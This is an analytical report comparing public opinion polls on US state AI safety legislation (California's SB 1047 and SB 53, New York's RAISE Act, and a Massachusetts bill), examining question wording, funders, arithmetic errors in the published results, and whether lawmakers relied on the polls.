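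On generous assumptions, chance could account for about 11 of the 55 points and the neutral option for another 11. That leaves about 33 points, or three-fifths of the gap, for the questions. Their real share is probably larger, because chance is as likely to have narrowed the gap as widened it, and the neutral respondents may not have leaned towards the bill. Their share would be smaller if Bold Decision's sample was very unusual. The questions probably produced most of the gap, and perhaps nearly all of it.

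"The questions" here includes the Chamber's jobs forecast, which respondents read just before the question on SB 1047.

The bill's lead shrank by 22 points over the joint poll's three questions. Different samples or dates cannot explain that fall, because the same people answered all three questions on the same occasion.

Omitting the opponents' case changed the results less than omitting the supporters' case did. YouGov's net figure was 29 points above the joint poll's, while the Chamber's was 55 points below it. One reason may be that support had little room to rise above 78%. Another is that the Chamber's question was more slanted than YouGov's, since it included the false claim about fines on small startups.

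None of the pollsters reported giving the rival descriptions of SB 1047 to random halves of the same sample, so the size of the wording effect has to be inferred by ruling out other causes. A poll of 1,000 people split into two groups of 500 could have detected a 33-point effect, because the margin of error on the difference in net support would be about 10 points before allowing for weighting. Each side had the money and means to run this experiment, but a campaign that wants a favourable headline has little reason to show how easily another description would change the result.

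### California or Washington

The polls appear to contradict one another just as badly on whether California should regulate AI or leave the job to Congress.

AIPI reported in July that respondents favoured state action by 57% to 16%. In the joint poll the margin was 47% to 34%, and in the Chamber's poll respondents preferred the federal government by 51% to 25%. The state's lead was therefore +41, +13 and −26 points, a spread of 67 points. That is wider than the gap on the bill, but much of it arises because each poll offered respondents a different choice.

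AIPI's July question did not mention the federal government. Respondents could say that California, as a centre of innovation, should "lead on regulating AI", or that "overly harsh regulations" could push companies out and the state should help them thrive. They were choosing between more and less regulation, and neither option suited someone who wanted a strict federal law and no state law, or someone who wanted California to lead with mild rules. The word "harsh" also biased the choice, since few people favour harsh rules. The result is good evidence that respondents wanted regulation, but it is almost no evidence of which government they wanted it from.

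For the joint poll, Colson and Ball asked about the two levels of government directly. As AIPI summarised the options, California could take the lead "if Congress remains inactive", or only the federal government could act, to avoid "a patchwork of confusing and innovation-deterring state laws". Each option came with a good reason to choose it. The condition about Congress helped the state's side but was realistic, because Congress had passed no comparable law.

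The Chamber's question was the shortest and the most neutrally worded. Rosenblatt's firm asked whether policies for the "safe and responsible development of AI" were best addressed at a federal or a state level, and gave no argument for either. But in the published order, the question came straight after the description of SB 1047, so respondents had just read that a state regulator might drive away investment and jobs. Respondents who hadn't read that description first might have been more favorable to state policy.

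The word "best" matters too. A voter can think that one national law would be better than fifty state laws and still want California to act while Congress does nothing. That voter would consistently choose the federal government in the Chamber's poll and the state in the joint poll. Rosenblatt therefore claims too much when he says that Californians wanted the federal government and "not California" to set AI policy. His respondents chose the level of government they thought best, and nobody asked them what California should do in the meantime.

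The pollsters described SB 1047 in different ways and got different answers. Their questions about which level of government should regulate AI mostly covered different things, so those results could all be roughly accurate. Only the joint poll addressed the decision California's legislators faced, which was whether to go ahead without Congress.

### An experiment on safety and innovation

Outside the fight over SB 1047, researchers have tested how much the aim of an AI rule affects people's views of it. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare invented options. The features of these options vary at random, so the researchers can isolate the effect of each one.

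Respondents saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, after a balanced account of the benefits and risks. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. In a choice between two options, that corresponds to winning roughly 56% of the time instead of 44%. The effect was about four times as large as the effect of either other feature. It appeared in all three fields of use and was among the strongest in the United States.

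This matters for the SB 1047 polls because Binder described the bill as a way to prevent catastrophic harm, while the Chamber's pollster did not mention safety. If safety is what people most want from AI rules, a description that omits it will lose the bill some supporters.

The 12-point effect in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cannot be used to estimate how much of the gap the wording explains. They varied the purpose of the rule, so respondents who preferred the safety version were choosing a different policy, whereas the rival pollsters described a single bill with a fixed purpose. The experiment also measured choices between two proposals, not support for one. As a rough comparison, support was 34 points lower in the Chamber's poll than in the joint poll, almost three times the experimental effect, so leaving out safety was probably only part of the reason for the gap.

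Another of their results suggests the same. Even the less popular kinds of proposal, including those that put innovation first, received average ratings above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so talking about innovation was not enough to make people dislike AI regulation. Most of the Chamber's respondents who took a side opposed SB 1047, probably because the poll's wording mentioned fines, bureaucrats and companies leaving.

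### Opinions after ten arguments

The experiment shows which aims people prefer, but its respondents did not hear organised arguments for and against a particular law. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented such arguments, at much greater length than any of the SB 1047 pollsters did. It surveyed 1,202 American adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and reported the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts from each side reviewed the material for accuracy and checked that the arguments were the strongest available.

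One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, to pass a test before anyone could use them. The government or an approved independent body would run the tests. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each was. The questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the full wording and ratings.

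| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should wait for clear evidence, because caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners on safety in pursuit of profit | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
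| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% | Companies have their own reasons to fix problems | 59% |
| Many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | Federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and add their own bias | 69% |

Most respondents found every argument on both sides convincing. After reading them all, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Overall support was 81% in a survey the programme ran in 2024.

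This helps explain the Chamber's result. The most persuasive objection was about bureaucrats, and 69% of respondents found it convincing. Only 20% opposed the proposal, so at least 49% found that objection convincing and still did not oppose the proposal. People can accept a point against a law and decide that the points in favour outweigh it. The Chamber's respondents also read about "state bureaucrats", but they saw no arguments in favour, so their opposition may have been a reasonable response to the only information they had.

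Respondents were also more likely to rate the supporting arguments "very convincing". Between 33% and 47% did so for each supporting argument, compared with 19% to 25% for each opposing argument. If voters generally feel this way about AI rules, a fair two-sided question will tend to produce majority support even when the opponents' case is sound.

The survey has weaknesses as a test of wording. Every respondent read all ten arguments, and nobody gave an opinion on the proposal beforehand, so the results cannot show how far the arguments moved anyone. The supporting arguments used vivid cases, including people who lost their homes after a false accusation of fraud, while the opposing arguments relied mostly on general principles. Before the arguments, respondents also read that testing would resemble the existing rules for new drugs, a comparison that supporters like and that one of the opposing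 arguments rejected. On the other hand, the last argument they read before deciding was an objection, and it was the one they rated most highly.

The proposal was also very different from SB 1047. It dealt with everyday decisions rather than catastrophic harm from the most expensive models, and a wrongful refusal of medical treatment is easier to imagine than an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. Respondents had no "not sure" option, which probably raised both support and opposition. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint and 15% called it "just tolerable", so a few of the 79% were lukewarm. The survey is good evidence that AI rules can keep their support when people hear strong objections, but it cannot show how much support a frontier AI bill would have had.

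### A later poll in Massachusetts

In 2026, the Massachusetts senate considered an economic development bill with AI safety provisions that were closer in subject to SB 1047. The bill would require major AI developers to create safety frameworks and would set up a commission to consider further measures, such as outside audits, according to the Boston broadcaster GBH. From 23 June to 1 July, pollsters interviewed 1,264 registered voters from the voter file by phone, text and online. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reported that 75% supported a package of proposed rules and 13% opposed it. The margin of error, including the effect of weighting, was ±3.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.8.

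Anthropic paid for the poll. GBH notes that the company has long favoured more oversight than many of its competitors do. MassINC published the results on a Monday in July, three days before the senate's scheduled debate. The Chamber's poll was timed similarly, but here a developer was using a poll to support regulation. In this case, the funder's position on regulation predicted the result better than the fact that it was an AI company.

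Net support was +62, close to the +66 that YouGov had found with the sponsors' one-sided description. MassINC presented the package as a response to severe risks such as chemical and biological harm and large cyberattacks, and 82% of respondents thought such risks were likely without regulation. Its release reports no arguments against the package. Like the Binder and YouGov results, this one therefore shows how well AI safety rules do when voters think mainly about danger, but not how the package would have fared against an organised opposing case.

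As in the joint poll, respondents were choosing whether to wait for the federal government, and a majority (66%) wanted Massachusetts to move ahead first.

The details help to narrow down which parts of the Chamber's question turned respondents against the bill. Asked who should enforce the rules, 39% of Massachusetts voters chose a new state agency or commission, 33% the attorney general and 13% the AI companies themselves. At least 77% supported each of nine specific measures, including a system of fines. (GBH gives average support for the nine as 56%, which is presumably the share who supported them strongly.) The Chamber's pollster had also told respondents about a new state agency and large fines, so neither seems likely to turn most voters against a bill by itself. The claim that the fines would fall on small startups and the warning about lost jobs are more plausible reasons for the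 opposition. But the comparison spans two states and two years, and only a randomised test of the Chamber's question, one sentence at a time, could confirm this explanation.

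## Polls on the 2025 bills: New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53

Polling on the 2025 bills was much more one-sided than polling on SB 1047. Supporters of New York's RAISE Act had a statewide poll in which 84% of voters backed it, and the act's opponents do not appear to have published one. Neither side seems to have published a poll on California's SB 53, although two surveys of Californians that year asked about some of the same issues.

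### The 84% for the RAISE Act

Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered New York voters online from 15 to 20 May 2025. Shelter (2025), the firm's head, reported on 9 June in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* that 84% supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Net support was +76, higher than in any of the polls on SB 1047. The legislature passed the act a few days later.

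The news site Empire Report ran Shelter's article as "sponsored content", so somebody presumably paid to place it. The article doesn't name its sponsor or whoever paid for the poll. According to his biography, Shelter has long worked for labour unions and for the committee that helps elect Democrats to the State Assembly. Alex Bores, who carried the RAISE Act in the Assembly, is a Democrat. These connections are a reason to read the results carefully, but they don't show that the committee paid for the poll.

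Shelter didn't print the question either. He described the act as requiring companies that develop the most advanced AI systems to test them before release for catastrophic risks such as disruptions to the power grid or "automated criminal activity". If the tests found serious threats, the companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. His description closely matches the one of SB 1047 that David Binder Research had read to Californians a year earlier. If Beacon's respondents heard something similar, the question was one-sided, and very high support was to be expected.

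Shelter's description fits the act only loosely. Under the June version's ban on dangerous releases, a company might have had to withhold a product, not just add safeguards. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), the ban covered harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes by a model acting without meaningful human control. The description left out the weapons provision, which is probably the easiest part of the act to support.

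The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* repeated Shelter's description almost word for word, but said that 84% of New Yorkers supported "the bill's goals". This claim is more accurate than Shelter's if respondents heard only what the act was meant to prevent.

Only 8% of Beacon's respondents took neither side. The Siena College Research Institute (2025) polled 805 registered New York voters in the same week, and 11% had no opinion on whether the state was on the right track. It's unlikely that more New Yorkers had a settled view of an AI bill than of how their state was doing.

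Some of the support also looks shallow. In Beacon's poll, 60% said the act would make families safer and 9% said it wouldn't. At least 24% of the sample therefore supported the act without saying it would make families safer.

Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for backing the act, because 64% of Beacon's respondents said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it and 4% said they were less likely. When AIPI asked a similar question about SB 1047 in July 2024, the advantage for legislators who backed the bill was much smaller, 38% to 16%. AIPI's respondents had read arguments against the bill, and if Beacon's had not, that would explain much of the difference. In both states, people who answered "more likely" may still vote based on other issues, such as rent or crime.

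### Whether the group results add up

A poll's overall result is the average of its group results, weighted by group size. Shelter reported support of 97% among Black voters, 90% among white voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If every respondent belonged to one of those groups, at least 55% of the sample would have to be Hispanic for the average to be as low as 84%.

Counting the voters outside the three groups Shelter listed doesn't solve the problem. New York's voters are roughly 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% something else. With those shares, the three groups would contribute 0.60 × 90 + 0.15 × 97 + 0.15 × 79, or 80.4 points, of the 84% overall support. The remaining tenth of voters would have to contribute the other 3.6 points, which means that only 36% of them supported the act. That is hard to believe, because no group in the article had support below 71%.

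Shelter may have swapped two of the numbers. If support was 79% among white voters and 90% among Hispanic voters, the three groups together would average almost exactly 84%. This is a guess that only the full results could confirm.

The other breakdowns are more plausible. Support was 87% in New York City, 82% in the suburbs and 83% upstate, which averages to about 84%. By party, it was 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among voters who belong to neither. About a quarter of the state's registered voters have no party, which would put the average at about 82%. Beacon's sample may have had too few of these voters, but that would change the main result only slightly.

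An error in the racial breakdown wouldn't make the 84% figure wrong. But publishing the topline and the results by group matters, because readers could have used them to check quickly for such an error.

### What the act's opponents used instead

Opponents of the RAISE Act based their case on jobs and investment and did not claim that voters agreed with them. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a group made up mostly of technology trade associations told the legislature's leaders that audits and pre-release reviews would slow an industry that improves its products by releasing and revising them. The group also objected that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models. The letter cites New York's 2,000 AI startups but does not cite any polls.

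One of the letter's better arguments concerned Empire AI, a state-backed research computing centre that the bill exempted. The coalition asked why any powerful models should be exempt if they are inherently dangerous. Supporters could reply that a public research centre has less reason to rush a product to market, but that difference in incentives doesn't make the centre's models any safer.

After the act passed, the AI Alliance warned lawmakers that it could drive talent and investment elsewhere. The alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, and universities such as Cornell and New York University. From 23 November, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the act, the alliance ran advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". By Field's estimate, they cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The advertisements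 said the act would slow a technology sector "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs", a figure that counts all jobs in the sector rather than predicted losses.

American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page that names no donors, went further and said that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk, but gave no estimate to support this. It was more careful in pointing out that the $100 million threshold counted a developer's lifetime spending rather than its spending on a single model, so a growing company could eventually cross it. But its conclusion that "every startup" would be covered doesn't follow, because most startups never train a frontier model.

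Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York City's technology companies, commissioned a poll on Empire AI, a public research centre that Hochul had proposed. For *Two Out of Three New Yorkers Support Empire AI Project* (2024), the firm HarrisX surveyed 1,008 registered voters online in February 2024, the year before the legislature took up the RAISE Act, and found that 67% supported the centre and 16% opposed it. This result is not evidence against regulation, because a voter could easily want both a public research centre and safety rules for private developers.

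HarrisX also surveyed New York City residents for Tech:NYC and one of its members, LinkNYC, which operates the city's public Wi-Fi kiosks. According to Tech:NYC's *New Yorkers Are Bullish on Tech*, 78% said technology companies had been good for the city, 76% supported policies to attract more of them and 64% expected AI to have a positive impact on the city. More than three-quarters also supported having a LinkNYC 5G pole in their neighbourhood. The article omits the sample size and question wording.

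These results seem to conflict with an independent statewide poll from March 2026. In Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, 43% of residents said the disadvantages of AI were too great and 37% said the advantages outweighed them. People upstate may be less keen on the technology industry than people in the city, and opinion may have become more negative over time. But Siena asked people to weigh benefits against harms, which is a harder question than whether AI will have a positive impact.

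When the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) said the act would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI", but didn't say that New Yorkers opposed it. The industry may have polled privately and disliked the results, or seen no need for a poll when only the governor was left to persuade.

### What Californians thought about the ideas in SB 53

Nobody seems to have commissioned a poll on SB 53, perhaps because it gave the two sides less to disagree about than SB 1047 had. An analysis for the California Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Anthropic supported it, and the fiercest objections to SB 1047, about liability and shutdowns, no longer applied.

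The best substitute is a survey YouGov carried out for Carnegie California, the state programme of the Carnegie Endowment, with funding from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish from 27 June to 24 July 2025, and the margin of error was ±3.4 points. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports no question on SB 53, but several of its questions came close to parts of the bill.

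| Idea in the Carnegie survey | In favour | Nearest provision of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should make AI companies test their most advanced systems and give a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% | Large developers must publish safety protocols and risk evaluations |
| The state should protect technology workers who report illegal uses of AI | 79% | Protects employees who reveal serious risks |
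| The state should create a public computing cluster for AI research | 45% | Creates CalCompute |

The 77% matches Binder's figure for SB 1047, though the Carnegie question mentioned no bill, no attorney general and no biological weapons. This suggests that Binder mostly measured how much people like the idea of safety testing. The Carnegie question was also one-sided and asked whether people agreed with a statement, which tends to raise support a little. Without a poll on SB 53, it's reasonable to infer that its basic idea was popular, but not that voters had judged the law.

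Support for whistleblowers was strongest, at 86% among Democrats and 84% among Republicans, with 8% of all respondents opposed. The parties split on the computing cluster, which 56% of Democrats favoured and more Republicans opposed than supported. Overall support for the cluster did not reach a majority, even though the question described the goal as AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all".

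Klaus and colleagues also asked which risks worried people most. Privacy came first, at 72%, and 56% named loss of human control over AI. Only 38% named the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological or radiological weapons, the kind of harm that frontier AI bills are mainly meant to prevent. Klaus and colleagues noted that people might have considered this danger and ranked it low, or might not have heard much about it. The ranking still suggests that supporters' polls made catastrophic harm more prominent than it was in most people's minds.

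Carnegie's survey contains an error. It reports that 67% of Californians agreed that AI safety should be a nationwide effort, but gives figures of 97% for people aged 45 and over and 69% for younger people. The overall figure can't be lower than the figures for both age groups. This mistake is at least as clear as the one in Beacon's racial breakdown, although Carnegie wasn't campaigning for a bill.

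### TechEquity's survey and its wording tests

TechEquity, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, commissioned a broader survey of 1,400 California adults, conducted from 29 April to 8 May 2025. One of the group's officers advised on the Carnegie survey, though Carnegie says it alone decided the questions. TechEquity's political arm, TechEquity Action, supported SB 53, according to a July analysis for the California Assembly.

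In the main result, 70% wanted strong laws on AI. TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) describes this in one place as support for laws "to make AI fair" and in another for safeguards against "the most common harms". Diffusion, the research firm that led the study, reports in its fuller account, *California AI Compass*, that people chose between strong laws to make AI "safe and secure" and trusting companies to innovate responsibly without government interference, which 18% preferred. Fairness, protection from common harms and security are different aims, and the same 70% can't be evidence of support for all of them.

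The choice also gave no obvious answer for people who wanted light rules, or rules for only the largest developers. SB 53 is roughly that kind of law, so the 70% is weak evidence about public opinion on it.

Diffusion called the results a "clear mandate for state-led regulation", but only 35% of respondents trusted the state government to control AI, while 59% did not. The figures for the federal government were 32% and 64%. Diffusion said that Californians were 9 points more likely to trust the state, but the difference was 3 points. The 9 points are the gap in net trust, which was −24 for the state and −33 for the federal government. *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025) reports similar mistrust in another poll that summer. UC Berkeley researchers asked 1,445 registered voters whether they trusted either party, the state or the federal government to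 regulate AI, and none was trusted by more than half.

The TechEquity and Carnegie survey results also differ on industry's role. Diffusion concluded that Californians did not want companies to help write the rules. In the Carnegie survey, 72% agreed that organisations investing in AI should help establish guidelines for its safe use. People may want to use companies' expertise without giving them control, with each survey's wording eliciting only part of that view.

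Unlike the pollsters on SB 1047, Diffusion's researchers ran experiments on their own wording. When they asked how important it was for America to advance AI, net importance was +20. When the question added "before China does", it was +35, although the phrase makes no claim about what a law would do. If half the sample saw each version, the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 10 points before weighting, so the effect is probably real.

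They also asked about software that automatically raised rents after the Los Angeles fires. When they called the software "artificial intelligence", 70% of respondents said this was bad, compared with 75% when they called it "unrestricted technology". A difference of about this size could be due to chance.

Diffusion also tested arguments, including one from the industry's side. Support for privacy rules on AI rose from 81% to 86% afterwards, which Diffusion took as a sign that knowledge strengthens support. But several of the arguments were messages the researchers had written to promote regulation, so the increase shows that the messages worked, not that better-informed people favour stricter laws. Respondents also took the industry's argument seriously, and even the "Alarmed Populists", Diffusion's name for the group most worried about AI, gave it a rating of 72%.

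### The Chamber's campaign in 2025

On 25 August 2025, in the closing weeks of the session, the California Chamber of Commerce launched "Keep California Leading the AI Race", a campaign of online advertisements and videos in response to SB 53 and other AI bills (CalChamber, 2025). The Chamber's president warned against "uneven, only-in-California regulations", and the campaign cited no poll.

In 2025, CalChamber said that an AI-related sector had employed about 111,000 Californians in 2023 and generated $1.86 billion in state income tax. In August 2024, its pollster had told voters that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years, about a hundred times as many. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one counted existing jobs in a single sector, but the contrast makes the earlier forecast look even less credible.

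The Chamber continued polling after Newsom signed SB 53. From 16 to 21 October, Bold Decision interviewed 1,513 likely voters for the Chamber about jobs and the cost of living, and 61% said that few or almost no new jobs were being created. The economy was a stronger subject for a business lobby than AI safety because voters already cared about it.

### Polls on whether Congress should override state laws

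By 2026 much of the argument had moved to Washington, where some members of Congress wanted a national law to replace state rules on AI. In November 2025, TechNet (2025), an association of technology companies, had published a survey of 1,978 registered voters nationwide. It found that 69% thought a single national standard was important so that AI startups could compete with bigger companies, and that 49% wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy, 17% the president and 14% someone else. Respondents who preferred state governments would have had to choose "someone else".

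The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, took the opposite side. It supported the RAISE Act and praised New York's legislators for standing firm against the industry (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). In May 2026 it had Public Policy Polling survey the districts of two members of Congress who had written a bill to limit state AI laws, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The group doesn't name its funders in its announcements.

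Public Policy Polling reached 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's district, nine in ten of them by text message. Its *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026) gives every question in order, which makes the poll much easier to check than Beacon's. In the question on frontier AI, the firm told voters that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" laws that protect people from "massive loss to human life, biological weapons, and chemical weapons". It then asked whether Congress should weaken these laws or keep them. Of those polled, 56% said keep them, 16% said weaken them and 29% were not sure.

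The question was heavily slanted. It left out the main reason for a federal law, that companies would have one set of rules to follow, and it exaggerated what California's law does. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which might help prevent a biological weapons attack but falls far short of stopping one.

Support of 56% is rather low for a question worded that way. The sponsors of SB 1047 had found 77% and 78% support with milder questions. The district is more conservative than the state, and 55% of respondents had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, so some may have been unwilling to side against a Republican congressman named in the question. The large share who were unsure suggests that many people noticed the question left out information, or did not know what Congress was considering.

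Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) presented the result as opposition to Obernolte's own efforts. It also reported that 43% would be less likely to vote for a candidate who weakened the laws, which were described in the question as "potentially life-saving AI guardrails".

The results were stronger in Trahan's district, where the firm surveyed 637 likely voters. According to Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 63% opposed weakening "existing laws governing catastrophic risk". Massachusetts was still considering its own rules for major AI developers at the time, so it's unclear which laws voters had in mind. Only 51% said they had serious concerns about Trahan backing policies supported by the executives who were "funding President Trump's ballroom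 and campaign". In a district represented by a Democrat, that question is as much about Trump as about AI.

TechNet's 69% and the Tech Oversight Project's 56% are compatible, because a voter can want one national standard and also want it to be at least as strict as California's. Neither group asked whether voters wanted both, though the answer would have been more useful to Congress than either result.

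### Rival polls on the RAISE Act's author

Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, and groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the race. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked him. Public First Action, partly funded by Anthropic, supported him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March each group gave a journalist a poll favorable to its side. Public First Action's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's put him at 11%, well behind Jack Schlossberg.

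A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also put Bores on 11%. Slanted descriptions are less likely to explain the difference between these polls, because a question about voting intention needs little more than a list of names. The polls may have reached different people or been taken at different times, and both groups could choose which results to share. Selective publication could also affect polls on bills. A group that commissions three surveys and publishes only the most favorable one misleads readers even if every question was fair.

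Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the June primary, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted. Bores's defeat therefore provides little evidence of what voters thought of the act.

### The industry-side case against advocacy polls

The sharpest attack on this kind of polling came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls a national survey on AI and the cost of living "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". The survey was by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, and wasn't about either state's bill. The article doesn't mention who funds ITIF.

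ITIF's best example is a question that made people choose between helping American workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and giving the companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. As ITIF points out, the question assumes that workers can gain only if companies lose. AIPI's August 2024 question on whether to act before or after a catastrophe had a similar fault.

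ITIF also objects that Blue Rose told respondents the economy was "rigged for the elite" and then presented 64% agreement as a finding. This charge is weaker because, in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), the 64% came from a question asking which of several views was closest to the respondent's own, so people could reject the idea. It also complains that the survey treated a cost-of-living crisis as settled fact. Wages may have risen, as ITIF says, but the pollsters had evidence that people felt worse off. Blue Rose Research (2026) had asked 6,265 people, and 61% said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, compared with 9% who said more affordable.

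Another objection is that the survey was meant to find messages that would help Democrats. AAPOR considers message testing legitimate, so this purpose alone doesn't discredit the answers, but they are best read as reactions to a campaign's arguments. Blue Rose disclosed the purpose in its slides, while Beacon didn't disclose its client.

ITIF's most serious charge concerns the claim, in a script for a political advertisement, that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports the number, and that measuring how well the claim wins votes amounts to "optimizing disinformation". The same objection applies to the jobs forecast in the Chamber's 2024 poll.

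## Whether lawmakers and governors treated the polls as evidence

The groups behind these polls wanted them to reach lawmakers and governors. AIPI was the most open about its plan, saying in its early August 2024 release that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and establish itself as an expert on AI policy. It also argued that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters wanted it.

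There is little sign that lawmakers or their staff cited the polls in official documents, that the text of a bill or the votes on it moved towards what a poll had found, or that a governor gave public opinion as a reason for signing or vetoing. Any of these would suggest that lawmakers took the results seriously. The polls appear mainly in newsletters, press releases and letters, where one side was trying to win an argument.

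### What committee staff cited

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the text, quotes letters from both sides and lists the organisations for and against it. In June 2024, legislative staff wrote a 36-page analysis of SB 1047 for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later wrote two analyses of SB 53 for the same committee, the 53-page *CalCompute* (2025) for a July hearing and the 29-page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) for a September hearing. None of the three analyses cites an opinion poll. The only "survey" in *CalCompute* is of whistleblower laws.

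For SB 1047, timing explains part of this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) was written for a hearing on 2 April, more than six weeks before David Binder Research began interviewing. The Assembly analysis was written for a hearing on 18 June, three days before Politico's newsletter reported Binder's 77%, so staff may not have seen the figure. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had presumably seen it, since Binder had finished the poll for the centre in May. The passage staff quoted from the fund's letter was about citizens' safety and national security, and did not mention voters.

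Eight surveys on SB 1047 were public by 2025, so timing cannot explain why staff left them out of both analyses of SB 53. Both analyses did recount SB 1047's history, including its main provisions and a long extract from Governor Newsom's veto message.

Instead, they mostly cited evidence about the technology. In 2025, for example, they described an MIT classroom exercise in which students got chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also cited expert opinion. The 2024 analysis begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, and later quotes the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading AI researchers signed.

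The analysis of SB 1047 also shows the committee changing the bill in response to arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. Staff quoted the complaint, and the committee amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The Chamber also objected to an exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, because a developer had to show that a model qualified before training it but could not test it until it was trained. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, though the Chamber probably wanted a different change. None of the three analyses treats a poll result this way.

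The format of the analyses may be partly to blame. Each ends with a list of registered positions, and in June 2024 the list for SB 1047 named 39 organisations in support and 19 opposed. It included small trade groups such as the Flasher Barricade Association, but the format had no obvious place for the views of voters.

Hearings left little time for polls either, since witnesses could quote a percentage but could hardly explain the question behind it. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) shows that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses on SB 1047, with two minutes each. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records almost the same rule in the Assembly's judiciary committee two weeks later. Bauer-Kahan applied her rule again when SB 53 came back in September 2025, according to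 CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

Written analyses are only part of the official record and would not show whether legislators in either state quoted a poll during a hearing or floor debate.

### The amendments of August 2024

The best chance to see whether a poll changed a bill came in early August 2024, when AIPI asked Californians about specific provisions of SB 1047 that Anthropic wanted to change and published the answers before Senator Wiener decided what to do. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, said voters rejected changes including "ending the Frontier Model Division" and "removing pre-harm liability", and told policymakers to take note of an "undeniable public mandate".

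Ten days after the survey ended, Wiener removed the division and narrowed enforcement. Two other AIPI questions, on redactions and whistleblowers, can be compared with what lawmakers did later.

| Provision | What AIPI's respondents preferred | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | 56% keep, 16% remove | Removed it from SB 1047 |
| Enforcement | 69% before any harm, 17% only after | Limited SB 1047's fines to cases of harm or imminent risk; under SB 53, allowed fines without any harm |
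| Published safety protocols | 51% no redactions, 25% allow them | Allowed redactions in both bills |
| Whistleblower protection | 69% broad and covering contractors, 17% only direct employees | Included contractors in SB 53 at first, then dropped them |

The revised bill dropped the division, contrary to what poll respondents wanted. It kept a Board of Frontier Models, but AIPI had asked about the division by name. The revisions only partly weakened enforcement, because the attorney general could still seek a fine over an imminent risk to public safety. That is weaker than what 69% of respondents wanted, but stronger than waiting for a catastrophe, which only 17% chose.

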